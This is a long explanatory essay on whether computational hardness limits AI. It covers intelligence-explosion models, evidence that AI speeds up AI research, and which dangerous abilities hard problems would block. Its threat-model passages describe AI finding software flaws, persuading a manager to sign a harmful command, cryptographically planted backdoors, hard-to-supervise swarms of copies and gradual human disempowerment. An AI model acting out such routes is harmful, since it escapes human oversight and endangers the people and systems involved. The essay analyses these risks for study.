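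Computing power also limits forecasts. Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions, along with the time step, takes 16 times as much arithmetic. Learned models have greatly reduced the computation needed to make a forecast. In 2023, Google DeepMind's GraphCast produced ten-day forecasts in about a minute, and they were more accurate on most measures than those of the leading physics-based system. But a better model can't recover information that no instrument recorded. People work around this limit by changing the task, and a machine can do the same. A pilot responds to turbulence as it comes instead of predicting it an hour ahead, and an insurer needs to know how many storms to expect in a typical decade, not the date of each one.

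### Four questions to ask about a claimed limit

Anyone who claims that computational hardness limits AI should be able to say which problem instances the limit applies to, what accuracy they assume, which resources they count, and whom they compare the machine with.

Scheduling is NP-hard, but that doesn't mean an AI couldn't draw up a hospital's staff rota. As with a school timetable, the rules barely change from one rota to the next, an imperfect answer is good enough, and the hospital can let a computer run overnight. A manager produces a workable rota every month without ever having solved an NP-hard problem in general, and the theorem gives no reason to think that a machine would do worse.

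It appears that no AI will be able to forecast whether it will rain on a particular street on a particular afternoon three months ahead noticeably better than the seasonal average does. This limit appears to hold for nearly every street and afternoon, with any feasible network of instruments and any amount of computing. But people can't make that forecast either, so a machine that fails to make it could still perform most cognitive tasks as well as they do.

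## Could computational hardness stop AI from rapidly improving itself?

A machine that performs most cognitive tasks as well as people do could also do AI research. In the main threat model based on runaway capability, AI speeds up AI research, the research yields better AI, and the better AI speeds up research again. The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities "could design even better machines", and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

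Later writers asked how strong the loop would be. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, treated this as a question about investment, asking whether an AI that puts its intelligence into improving itself gains enough ability to keep the process going. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in 2014 that the speed of improvement equals the effort applied divided by "recalcitrance", or how hard the system is to improve. If the AI supplies most of the effort, and recalcitrance rises more slowly than the AI's ability, improvement accelerates.

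In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, a fictional company automates coding in early 2027, then the rest of AI research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of that year. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such speed would be dangerous because AI abilities could advance faster than safety research and society's ability to respond, and a single AI with bad goals could corrupt all its successors.

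### Naam's argument from non-linear difficulty

In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, the technologist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam argues that a sudden takeoff is very unlikely because interesting problems get harder faster than they get bigger. His example is computational chemistry, where exact simulation is intractable beyond a few electrons and even the fastest approximate methods take time proportional to the square of the problem's size. By analogy, he supposes that designing a mind of intelligence N takes N² effort. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor 40% more intelligent than itself. That successor could manage a further 19%, and the gains from all generations together would double the first AI's intelligence.

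We can reproduce these figures by giving every generation the same period to work in. Suppose a team with intelligence 1 does one unit of work in that period and builds an AI with intelligence 2. Reaching intelligence N then takes N²/4 units of work. The AI does two units of work in the next period, which is enough to reach 2.83, and its successor reaches 3.36. The process levels off at 4, because an AI with intelligence 4 does four units of work per period and needs all of them to design an equally intelligent successor.

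The ceiling comes from assuming that each AI starts from scratch and stops when the period ends. Reaching level 5.66 takes eight units of research in total. An AI at level 4 could do that in two periods, or in one if it kept the four units that produced its own design. Real researchers build on earlier work, so a better model has to let research accumulate.

### A model in which research accumulates

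Suppose that a system at level I does research at rate I, and that reaching level I takes I^p units of research in total. The total then grows at rate I, so d(I^p)/dt = I, which gives

dI/dt = I^(2−p)/p

The table starts from I = 1. One unit of time is how long a system at level 1 takes to do one unit of research.

| Research needed to reach level I | Type of growth | Level at time 100 | Level at time 10,000 |
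|---|---|---|---|
| √I (p = ½) | Explosive | Infinite at time 1 | – |
| I (p = 1) | Exponential | 2.7 × 10⁴³ | about 10⁴³⁴³ |
| I² (p = 2) | Linear | 51 | 5,001 |
| I³ (p = 3) | Square root of time | 8.2 | 82 |
| e^I | Roughly logarithmic | 6.2 | 11.6 |

If p is below 1, the level goes to infinity in finite time. No physical system would do this, so the formula must fail at some point, but it could describe a period of very fast growth before then. With p = 2, Naam is right that there is no takeoff, but the level keeps growing at a steady rate instead of stopping after it doubles.

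David Chalmers's 2010 defence of the intelligence explosion relies on a similar assumption, the "proportionality thesis", which says roughly that a given percentage increase in intelligence brings at least as large a percentage increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Naam's shrinking gains of 40% and then 19% violate it. David Thorstad argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2022) that Chalmers and Bostrom both rely on implausible assumptions about growth. Even if neither has justified those assumptions, it doesn't follow that p is large.

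### The choice of scale

The value of p depends on how we measure intelligence. Suppose we use a test score S, and reaching a score of S takes S² units of research, as in Naam's example. A system with twice the score might do eight times as much research per day. Then d(S²)/dt = S³, or dS/dt = S²/2, and S goes to infinity in finite time. In general, if the research needed to reach S grows as S^p and research output grows as S^q, growth is explosive in this way when q is greater than p. The claim that "designing intelligence is an N² problem" gives a value for p but not for q, so it can't tell us whether growth will be explosive.

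We can avoid this ambiguity by defining I as the rate at which a system does research, but then we have to measure p on that scale. Whether growth looks linear or exponential also depends on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess ratings, which are logarithms of playing strength. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating grows linearly, while its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow tenfold each time.

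Taking the logarithm doesn't hide a true explosion, because if a quantity goes to infinity in a finite time, so does its logarithm. But an apparent explosion can come from the choice of measure. If a system's accuracy reaches 100%, its average time between mistakes becomes infinite, even if nothing remarkable has happened. Ord warns that METR's time horizon could go to infinity in a similar way while a model still lacked abilities that the test tasks don't require.

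Complexity theory gives neither p nor q. The N² in computational chemistry describes how running time grows with the size of the system simulated, and intelligence isn't the size of an input. No known theorem establishes how much research it takes to find a better training method.

The closest thing to a relevant bound is on matrix multiplication, which takes up most of the arithmetic in training. The AI proof that its exponent is 9/4 means that no method can multiply two n × n matrices in fewer than about n^(9/4) steps. For n = 10,000, that is a billion steps, compared with a trillion for the school method. Ignoring constant factors, an AI could therefore speed up the multiplication of such matrices by at most a factor of about 1,000. The theorem doesn't limit how much more it could save by designing a network that needs fewer multiplications.

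### Gwern's reply to the complexity argument

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern reconstructs the general argument from complexity in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Its main premises are:

1. Most tasks that an intelligent agent needs to solve belong to hard classes, such as the NP-hard problems.
2. An agent can solve such tasks only when they are small.
3. The best agent can therefore solve only slightly larger ones than its rivals.
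4. Solving slightly larger problems brings only slightly greater rewards.
5. Slightly greater rewards have only small long-term consequences.

It follows that each AI would have only a small effect, and a further claim in the argument is that all AIs together would too. Gwern thinks all five premises are questionable or false. Against premise 1, Gwern lists ways to avoid worst-case hardness, such as accepting approximate answers.

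Gwern objects to premise 3 because complexity classes ignore constant factors. Two agents can face the same growth in difficulty while one is thousands of times faster because it has better code and specialised chips. An AI could also obtain more hardware. The objection is strong if the computation required grows polynomially, but weak if it grows exponentially, because faster hardware then helps little. Building more hardware also takes factories and years, so the appeal to more hardware does little to support the fastest versions of the threat model, in which AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips.

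Gwern objects to premises 4 and 5 on the grounds that small advantages can still bring large rewards. Using chess ratings from 2016, Gwern calculates that the program Komodo would beat Magnus Carlsen at his best in about 94% of games and 99.8% of five-game matches. Advantages in business and investment can also compound. However, a small edge can win the whole prize in chess, and many tasks are not like that. Compounding can also be slow. An investor who earns 1% a year more than a rival takes about 70 years to become twice as rich as the rival.

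Gwern's last reply is that software can be copied, so AI could transform society even if no single AI were better than a person at any task. Producing a human world champion at Go takes more than 15 years and a pool of millions of children, while a Go program is easy to copy to another computer. This argument is strong for most of the economy but weaker for AI research, where the copies would share the same chips and might all pursue the same ideas or make the same mistakes.

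Gwern says that any one of these objections destroys the argument. A false premise does leave the conclusion unsupported, but that gives no reason to expect runaway growth. Gwern also concludes that deriving limits on AI from computing resources would require a much more detailed analysis, connecting the performance of algorithms to real tasks and to the extra resources an AI could obtain.

### Returns to software research

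Economists have made the loop easier to measure by replacing intelligence with software efficiency, A. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers of the same ability. The returns to software research, r, are the number of times A doubles when cumulative research doubles. Reaching efficiency A therefore takes cumulative research proportional to A^(1/r). If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research proceeds at a rate proportional to A. This is the earlier model with p = 1/r, so growth is explosive if r is above 1.

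The same condition follows from comparing one doubling with the next. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of 2^(1/r − 1), which is below 1 only if r is above 1. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a factor of 1,024) |
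|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 1,023 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 25 years |
| 1 | The same | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 3.3 years |

Ord sets out a version with two separate obstacles. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, so output grows only as the number of researchers to the power λ, which is at most 1. Ideas also become harder to find, which slows progress by a factor of A^β. With C for the amount of computing power and δ for a constant,

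dA/dt = δ × (C × A)^λ × A^(1−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises over time when λ is greater than β, and r is the ratio λ/β.

Naam's other example is Intel. He notes that it uses tens of thousands of people and perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, yet the time per doubling has stayed roughly constant. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the density of a chip took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore doubled just over four times while density doubled about 20 times, so r was nearly 5 by this rough measure. Intel's progress didn't speed up out of control because people did the essential work, and better chips did not double the number of people. We don't yet know what happens when AI does that work.

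Estimates of r for AI software vary widely. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. They estimated that full automation of AI research would have about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. But he says he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data are needed.

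Nobody can observe r directly, because AI has never done all the research. Estimates rely on past work by people, when the number of researchers and their computing power were both growing, so it is hard to tell which caused the progress. The value of r could also fall as the best improvements run out. The model only accounts for an increase in the number of researchers, so it could underestimate growth if AI also becomes better at research.

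### Time for each turn of the loop

The equations assume that every improvement takes effect at once, but an AI has to design, train and test its successor. Ord calls the time for one turn of this loop the generation time, and shows that an explosion to infinity in a finite time requires it to shrink towards zero quickly enough. This is because a system that gains a finite amount each turn needs infinitely many turns to reach infinity, however fast its gains grow. Turns of 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ of a year and so on would all fit within two years, but turns of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ of a year and so on would not fit within any fixed period, because their sum grows without limit.

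Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Changing the software around a model takes seconds, but a better pretraining method takes months and a new generation of chipmaking machines can take decades. This makes a literal singularity less likely, but growth could still be very fast. If each generation doubled AI's efficiency and took at least a month, efficiency could grow 4,096-fold in a year.

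### Waiting for experiments

Designing a training method also requires testing it, and using AI to do the research doesn't provide more chips for experiments. If half of a project's time goes on thinking and writing code, and the other half on waiting for experiments to run, AI that does the first half instantly only doubles the speed of the project. Linch (2026) applies this reasoning to observed progress in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, and argues that because AI assistance adds no chips or data, it must speed up the research work by far more than double to double overall progress. If progress grew as the square root of research work, for example, doubling progress would take four times the work.

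Even AI 2027 assumes a substantial bottleneck. In March 2027 its fictional company runs 200,000 copies of an AI that codes better than any person, yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as it would be without AI.

Those who doubt that experiments will hold AI back reply that researchers can choose experiments more carefully, stop unpromising ones early and test ideas on small models. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. These replies are strongest when small experiments are informative. But as the discussion of scaling exponents showed, some of the most valuable methods look unremarkable at small scale, so testing them takes a lot of computing power.

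The data do not settle the dispute. In 2025 the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily AI companies can replace computing power with research labour. One estimate implied that companies can do so easily, which would allow an intelligence explosion. Another, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that they can hardly do so at all.

### How much AI research does AI do now?

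Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic's AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. Code output can grow faster than progress, so METR looked for the effect on the models themselves.

METR spent 11 weeks working with internal data and interviews for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Zinner (2026) reports in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?* that most of the METR staff involved think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR tentatively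 attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate is fragile, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed and dropping to 1.4 if other companies' models are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Still, a company apparently progressing about twice as fast, mainly because of AI, is the best evidence so far that AI has begun to meaningfully speed up its own development. This evidence came weeks after Naam wrote that there were no signs of acceleration.

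A useful tool can double the speed of research once, so a doubled pace doesn't show that each improvement speeds up the next. Zinner notes that Anthropic's earlier reports had suggested a one-time jump due to a single exceptional model, Mythos Preview. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's result as several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

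Choosing between these views requires several generations of data, and even that may not be enough. The survey *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) warns that gains over a few generations need not continue, because computing power may run short and checking each improvement may take more resources. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the form of growth.

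AI agents do worse when tested on whole research projects. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as conference reviewers would. The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers were rejected, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents tested promising ideas on tiny or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. They also left more than half of their model budget unspent.

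In a test by Epoch AI, agents had to invent a training technique as good as one that people had recently found. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that the best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. Both tests are small. In the first, the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and the main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, which newer models have overtaken.

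These failures are compatible with METR's findings, because agents can greatly speed up research by doing the engineering while people choose the questions and judge the answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026) describes this as the current division of labour and notes that progress could slow down as well as speed up. As long as people do an essential part of the work, their speed limits the self-improvement loop, just as waiting for experiments does.

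Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They expect AI abilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society. For example, an AI might design drugs much faster, but each drug would still need years of clinical trials. This is a strong reason to expect AI's economic effects to lag behind its abilities. It is a weaker reason to expect slow self-improvement inside an AI company, which can use a better model in its own research without waiting for hospitals or regulators. Kapoor and colleagues take such self-improvement seriously and plan to keep testing how far it has gone.

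### Levelling off above human ability

The strength of the loop therefore depends on the returns to research, how much computing power the research needs, and how much of the work AI can do. These are empirical matters, and no hardness theorem determines any of them.

The self-improvement loop must level off eventually, because any given amount of hardware limits what even the best possible software can do. Ord sketches a path on which growth speeds up as AI takes over the research, becomes a fast exponential once the time between AI generations stops shrinking, and then flattens. It could flatten because of limits on chips, training data or neural networks as a method, or because the AI that started the process was not good enough to get far.

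Gwern argues that improvement will end somewhere above human intelligence. This isn't guaranteed, given Ord's last possibility, but there is no known reason for a limit to lie near the human level. Skull size and the energy available from food constrain a brain but not a data centre. By Gwern's figures, the human brain has about 113 times as many neurons as a cat's. Even if each extra neuron added less than the one before, the difference was enough for people to reshape the planet. A self-improvement loop with diminishing returns could likewise slow down and stop, and still leave AI far more capable than people.

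## Which dangerous abilities would hard problems block?

An AI system that never improved itself could still be dangerous if it could break into computers or manipulate people on a large scale. Keith Adams, who helped start Facebook's AI research lab in 2013, thinks computational hardness limits such abilities too. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, points out that "intelligence" has no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about it or calculate its limits. He thinks fears of superintelligence rest on intuition as a result. "NP-hard", by contrast, has an exact meaning that does not depend on who is trying to solve the problem. Adams describes our natural goals as "boxed in on all sides by hard problems", and expects a superintelligent machine to be boxed in too. If society wants further barriers around AI, he would build them from hard problems,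 as cryptographers do.

If P ≠ NP, Adams is right that no machine can solve NP-hard problems efficiently in every case. But how dangerous a machine is depends on how its abilities compare with people's. In a passage quoted in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Scott Aaronson writes that to defeat humanity, robots would not need to solve arbitrary NP problems, only to have "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave us.

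In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that perfect chess on an n × n board takes exponential time, without relying on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Yet programs that play imperfectly on the ordinary board beat every human player. Faster computers also still help, even though the number of possible lines of play grows exponentially. If each position allows 35 moves and a program examines every line, a computer a million times faster lets it look only about four turns further ahead, since 35⁴ is about 1.5 million. But between otherwise equal players, the one that looks four turns further ahead usually wins.

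We also don't need to define intelligence to discuss a threat, because we can describe the task instead. For example, we can test whether a model can find an unknown flaw in a particular web server. For each dangerous ability, we can then ask whether it requires solving a hard problem in general.

### Abilities that need only a good enough answer

No program can find every flaw in every piece of software, but an attacker needs only one flaw in one target. Suppose a target has 50 flaws and a model has an independent 5% chance of finding each. The model finds at least one with probability 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. A defender with a 95% chance of finding each flaw would find all 50 only about 8% of the time. But the defender can run the attacker's model first and repair whatever it finds, which may leave the attacker little to find. The outcome depends on who has the better model and how quickly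 people install repairs. In 2026, models from several companies entered real outside systems during security tests.

A persuader only has to do better than its rivals. It doesn't have to find the most persuasive possible message, which would be a hopeless search, since a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁴⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The known limits on persuasion come from how people respond, which hardness theorems don't predict. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent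 of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

In biology, Niles Pierce and Erik Winfree proved in 2002 that a standard form of protein design is NP-hard. The task is to find the amino acids that make a protein of a given shape most stable. The next year, Brian Kuhlman, David Baker and colleagues designed a 93-amino-acid protein with a shape unknown in nature, and the real molecule matched the design closely. Designers can avoid the hardest cases by picking a target that looks manageable and testing candidates in a laboratory. Someone who wanted to cause harm might not need a new design, because dangerous pathogens already exist. The obstacles would then be materials, laboratory skill and the safeguards around both, which hardness theorems don't cover.

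Of these abilities, long-range forecasting comes closest to being blocked. Chaos limits detailed weather forecasts to a few weeks, and a scheme that depended on predicting particular chaotic events years ahead would fail for the same reason. But a small edge is valuable in many uses of forecasting. Someone with a 51% chance of winning each of 10,000 independent, equal, even-money bets comes out ahead about 98% of the time. An agent can also act on the world instead of predicting it. *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes Freeman Dyson's paraphrase of John von Neumann: "All processes that are unstable we shall control." For example, we can't predict which way a pencil balanced on its point will fall, but we can choose the direction by pushing it.

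Strategy is also a matter of doing better than an opponent. Two-player no-limit poker has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points, far too many to examine, yet a program called Libratus beat four leading professionals at it in 2017. It worked out a strategy for a simplified version of the game and refined it during play. Politics and war have no fixed rules, and a program can't practice them as much as it can practice poker, so they may be much harder to learn, though human strategists lack that practice too.

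### Ciphers and the search for shortcuts

Breaking sound encryption is different because a nearly correct key is normally as useless as a random one. Many ciphers use a 128-bit key, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. A billion computers that each tested a billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try them all. Each extra bit doubles the attacker's work but adds very little to the user's.

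Digital signatures, which show that a message came from the holder of a secret key, similarly protect against forgery. If a power station accepts only signed commands and the signature scheme is sound, an AI without the key cannot forge a command, however capable it is.

Someone could break a cipher by finding a shortcut that avoids the search. Ciphers need average-case hardness, which P ≠ NP would not guarantee (see "How can a problem be hard in theory and manageable in practice?"). Of the most important types, one relies on factoring and another on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Neither factoring nor the lattice problems used in practice are known to be NP-hard. People trust these ciphers mainly because years of attacks have failed, and AI can now attempt many more.

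In November 2026, rumours spread that an AI had broken RSA, which relies on factoring being hard. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that the rumours were false. The actual discovery, which Anthropic published on 30 November, was an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two US standards designed to withstand quantum computers. A large enough quantum computer could break RSA. ML-KEM already protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, usually in combination with an older method.

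Anthropic's attack itself needs a quantum computer. Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, explains that it takes quasi-polynomial time, roughly n^(log n) steps, where n here describes the lattice's structure. This formula leaves out enormous constants. If the count were exactly n^(log₂ n), the attack would take 256⁸ = 2⁶⁴ steps for the standards, which use n = 256, and large organisations can already perform that many on ordinary computers. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated with help from AI models how many operations the attack would really need. Its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) puts the number far above 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, even for the smallest versions of the standards.

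Growth rates alone don't determine what is feasible at a particular size, though sceptics about AI often treat them as if they did. Here the same mistake would make a cipher look broken when it is not. The growth rate still matters for the future because, as Aaronson notes, researchers often improve such constants. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on the main lattice ciphers, and no better quantum attack on those that use less structured lattices. CIRG recommends that organisations keep moving to the new standards, combine schemes based on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace. If two schemes each have a 5% chance of failing within a decade, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%.

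Adams wrote in April that serious people were mostly not worried about AI making cryptography obsolete. By December, US agencies wanted organisations to upgrade their encryption, and ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google supported the call. Matishak and Martin note that the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several older methods, but did not say that anyone had broken them. Experts quoted in Geller's *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. But in *Every call* (2026), Aaronson writes that it would be "astonishing" luck if every current scheme survived the new AI mathematicians unharmed. Adams's plan to build barriers from hard problems is therefore reasonable,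 but nobody can be sure which problems will stay hard.

Zhang (2026), in *What AI Cannot Solve*, asks whether ciphers could be based on problems that no algorithm can solve, such as the halting problem (deciding whether any given program will eventually stop). Zhang acknowledges that proving no algorithm solves every instance of a problem does not make the instances used in a real cipher secure. An attacker can always find a key of fixed length by trying every possibility, so only the time this takes protects the key.

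Zhang's own example shows the difficulty. Alice and Bob share a secret string, say 1011. Alice publishes a scrambled version of it along with a random string, say 0110, and counts the positions where the secret and the random string both have a 1. The count is one, which is odd, so she flips her one-bit message before sending it. Bob makes the same count and flips the bit back. With longer strings, the message is safe if no eavesdropper can feasibly unscramble the secret. That is an ordinary hardness assumption, and Zhang says it doesn't follow from any undecidability theorem.

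### Getting around a cipher

An attacker who can't solve the problem underlying a cipher can still bypass the cipher by getting the key or the message some other way. *Complexity no Bar to AI* lists methods that the NSA used, according to documents leaked by Edward Snowden. They include intercepting computers in the post to implant bugs, tapping the private cables between data centres, and stealing keys. None of these requires a fast way to factor large numbers.

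An AI that is good at finding software flaws could similarly read a message on the recipient's phone after the phone has decrypted it, and one that is good at persuading people could talk a manager at the power station into signing a harmful command. The signature would be genuine, so the controls would accept the command. Encryption still helps because it forces an attacker to compromise devices or people one by one, risking being caught each time, rather than read everything that crosses a network.

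### Checking an answer or checking a whole program

Hardness also helps defenders when answers are much easier to check than to find. If a model proposes values to satisfy a formula, or a proof in Lean, a computer can check the answer, so defenders don't need to trust the model. But the check covers only the stated requirement. For example, a proof that a program sorts lists correctly doesn't show that the program keeps the lists private.

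Checking that a program will behave well on every input is much harder. Henry Rice proved in 1953 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. For example, if a verifier could always tell whether a program will ever delete a file, we could use it to solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For any program Q, we could write a new program that simulates Q and then deletes a file. The new program would delete the file if and only if Q stops, so running the verifier on it would show whether Q stops.

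Real systems are finite, so one could in principle test every input, but a controller with 300 yes-or-no inputs has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible combinations. Deciding whether any of them triggers a forbidden output is NP-complete in general. Testing a random sample gives a weaker guarantee. If a system passes 3,000 random tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails on less than about 0.1% of inputs drawn the same way. A service that handles a million requests a day might still fail on up to 1,000 of them, and the guarantee doesn't cover inputs that an attacker chooses.

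Cryptography can also work against the defender. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues showed that someone training a model could plant a backdoor that responds only to inputs carrying a valid digital signature. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly find such an input by testing the model. Unlike Rice's theorem, this result rests on average-case hardness, so it applies to typical keys and not just to specially constructed programs.

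### A claimed proof that alignment cannot be verified

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026) uses theorems of this kind to argue that no algorithm can certify the safety of AGI systems "infallibly, completely, and tractably". A complete verifier approves every safe system. The paper also claims that a self-modifying system can have a lasting safety certificate only after its behaviour has stopped changing.

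For systems with unlimited inputs, the first claim follows from Rice's theorem. For finite systems, it relies on a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot, which implies that no algorithm can certify a safety property across all finite hardware configurations. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search could settle the question for any single finite system, and that this search is proven intractable only in the worst case.

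The argument therefore has much the same weakness as van Rooij and colleagues' proof that human-level AI is unlearnable. A verifier that fails on some programs may still work on the one a developer wants to use. Developers can also give up completeness and reject every program they cannot prove safe. Many programming tools already do this, and so reject some programs that would have run correctly. Developers may have to sacrifice useful systems as a result, and Gumbau Mezquita describes methods of containing AI as sacrifices of this kind.

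The claim about self-modification covers almost any rule by which a program might rewrite itself, but some programs that keep changing under such a rule can still be given a lasting safety certificate. Suppose a program counts as safe if it always gives an answer and the answer is an even number. The rewriting rule adds 2 to every answer, unless the program answers its first two questions differently, in which case it adds 3. This exception makes some safe programs unsafe, as the theorem requires, so no algorithm can decide for every program whether the rule preserves its safety status. But if a program's first version answers 2 to every question, the next version answers 4, the one after that answers 6, and so on. A one-line proof shows that every version of this program is safe, even though its behaviour never stops changing.

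Real safety is much harder to define than evenness. Nobody knows how to write "does no serious harm" as a mathematical property of a model's outputs, and developers do not design neural networks to be easy to verify. These are better reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove an advanced AI safe.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that using one AGI to supervise another leads to an endless regress, because each supervisor would need a supervisor of its own. This is a problem for anyone who wants a complete guarantee, but an imperfect supervisor could still prevent some harm, just as an auditor can catch fraud without predicting everything a company will do.

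### Threats without runaway growth

Complexity arguments do least to rule out misuse. Skilled people can already write convincing scam messages and break into poorly protected computers, so these tasks are feasible, and a model needs only the same abilities to help a criminal do them. Sound encryption would prevent some misuse, such as reading intercepted messages. Otherwise, the risk depends on who can use the model, what safeguards it has, and how well potential victims protect themselves.

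Large numbers of copies could be dangerous even if each were no more capable than a person. The computing power needed to run them grows only roughly linearly with their number. In a search for a secret key, a million copies can handle keys only about 20 bits longer than one copy can, but they can talk to a million people at once or examine a million programs for flaws. Hardness would therefore restrict them only if their plan depended on a search that grows exponentially. Supervising them would be difficult even if each decision were easy to check. If every copy made 100 decisions a day and a person could review 100, checking them all would take a million people.

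Hard problems would not block a gradual loss of human influence, because AI would only have to be preferable to a person at each task it took over. Jan Kulveit and colleagues described in 2025 how companies and governments could hand over one task after another because AI did each more cheaply or better, without any AI seizing power. If institutions handed over 10% of the remaining decisions each year, people would make about 12% of the original decisions after 20 years. This could be harder to reverse if AI's advice is hard to verify, because people who cannot check the advice cannot easily tell when to overrule it.
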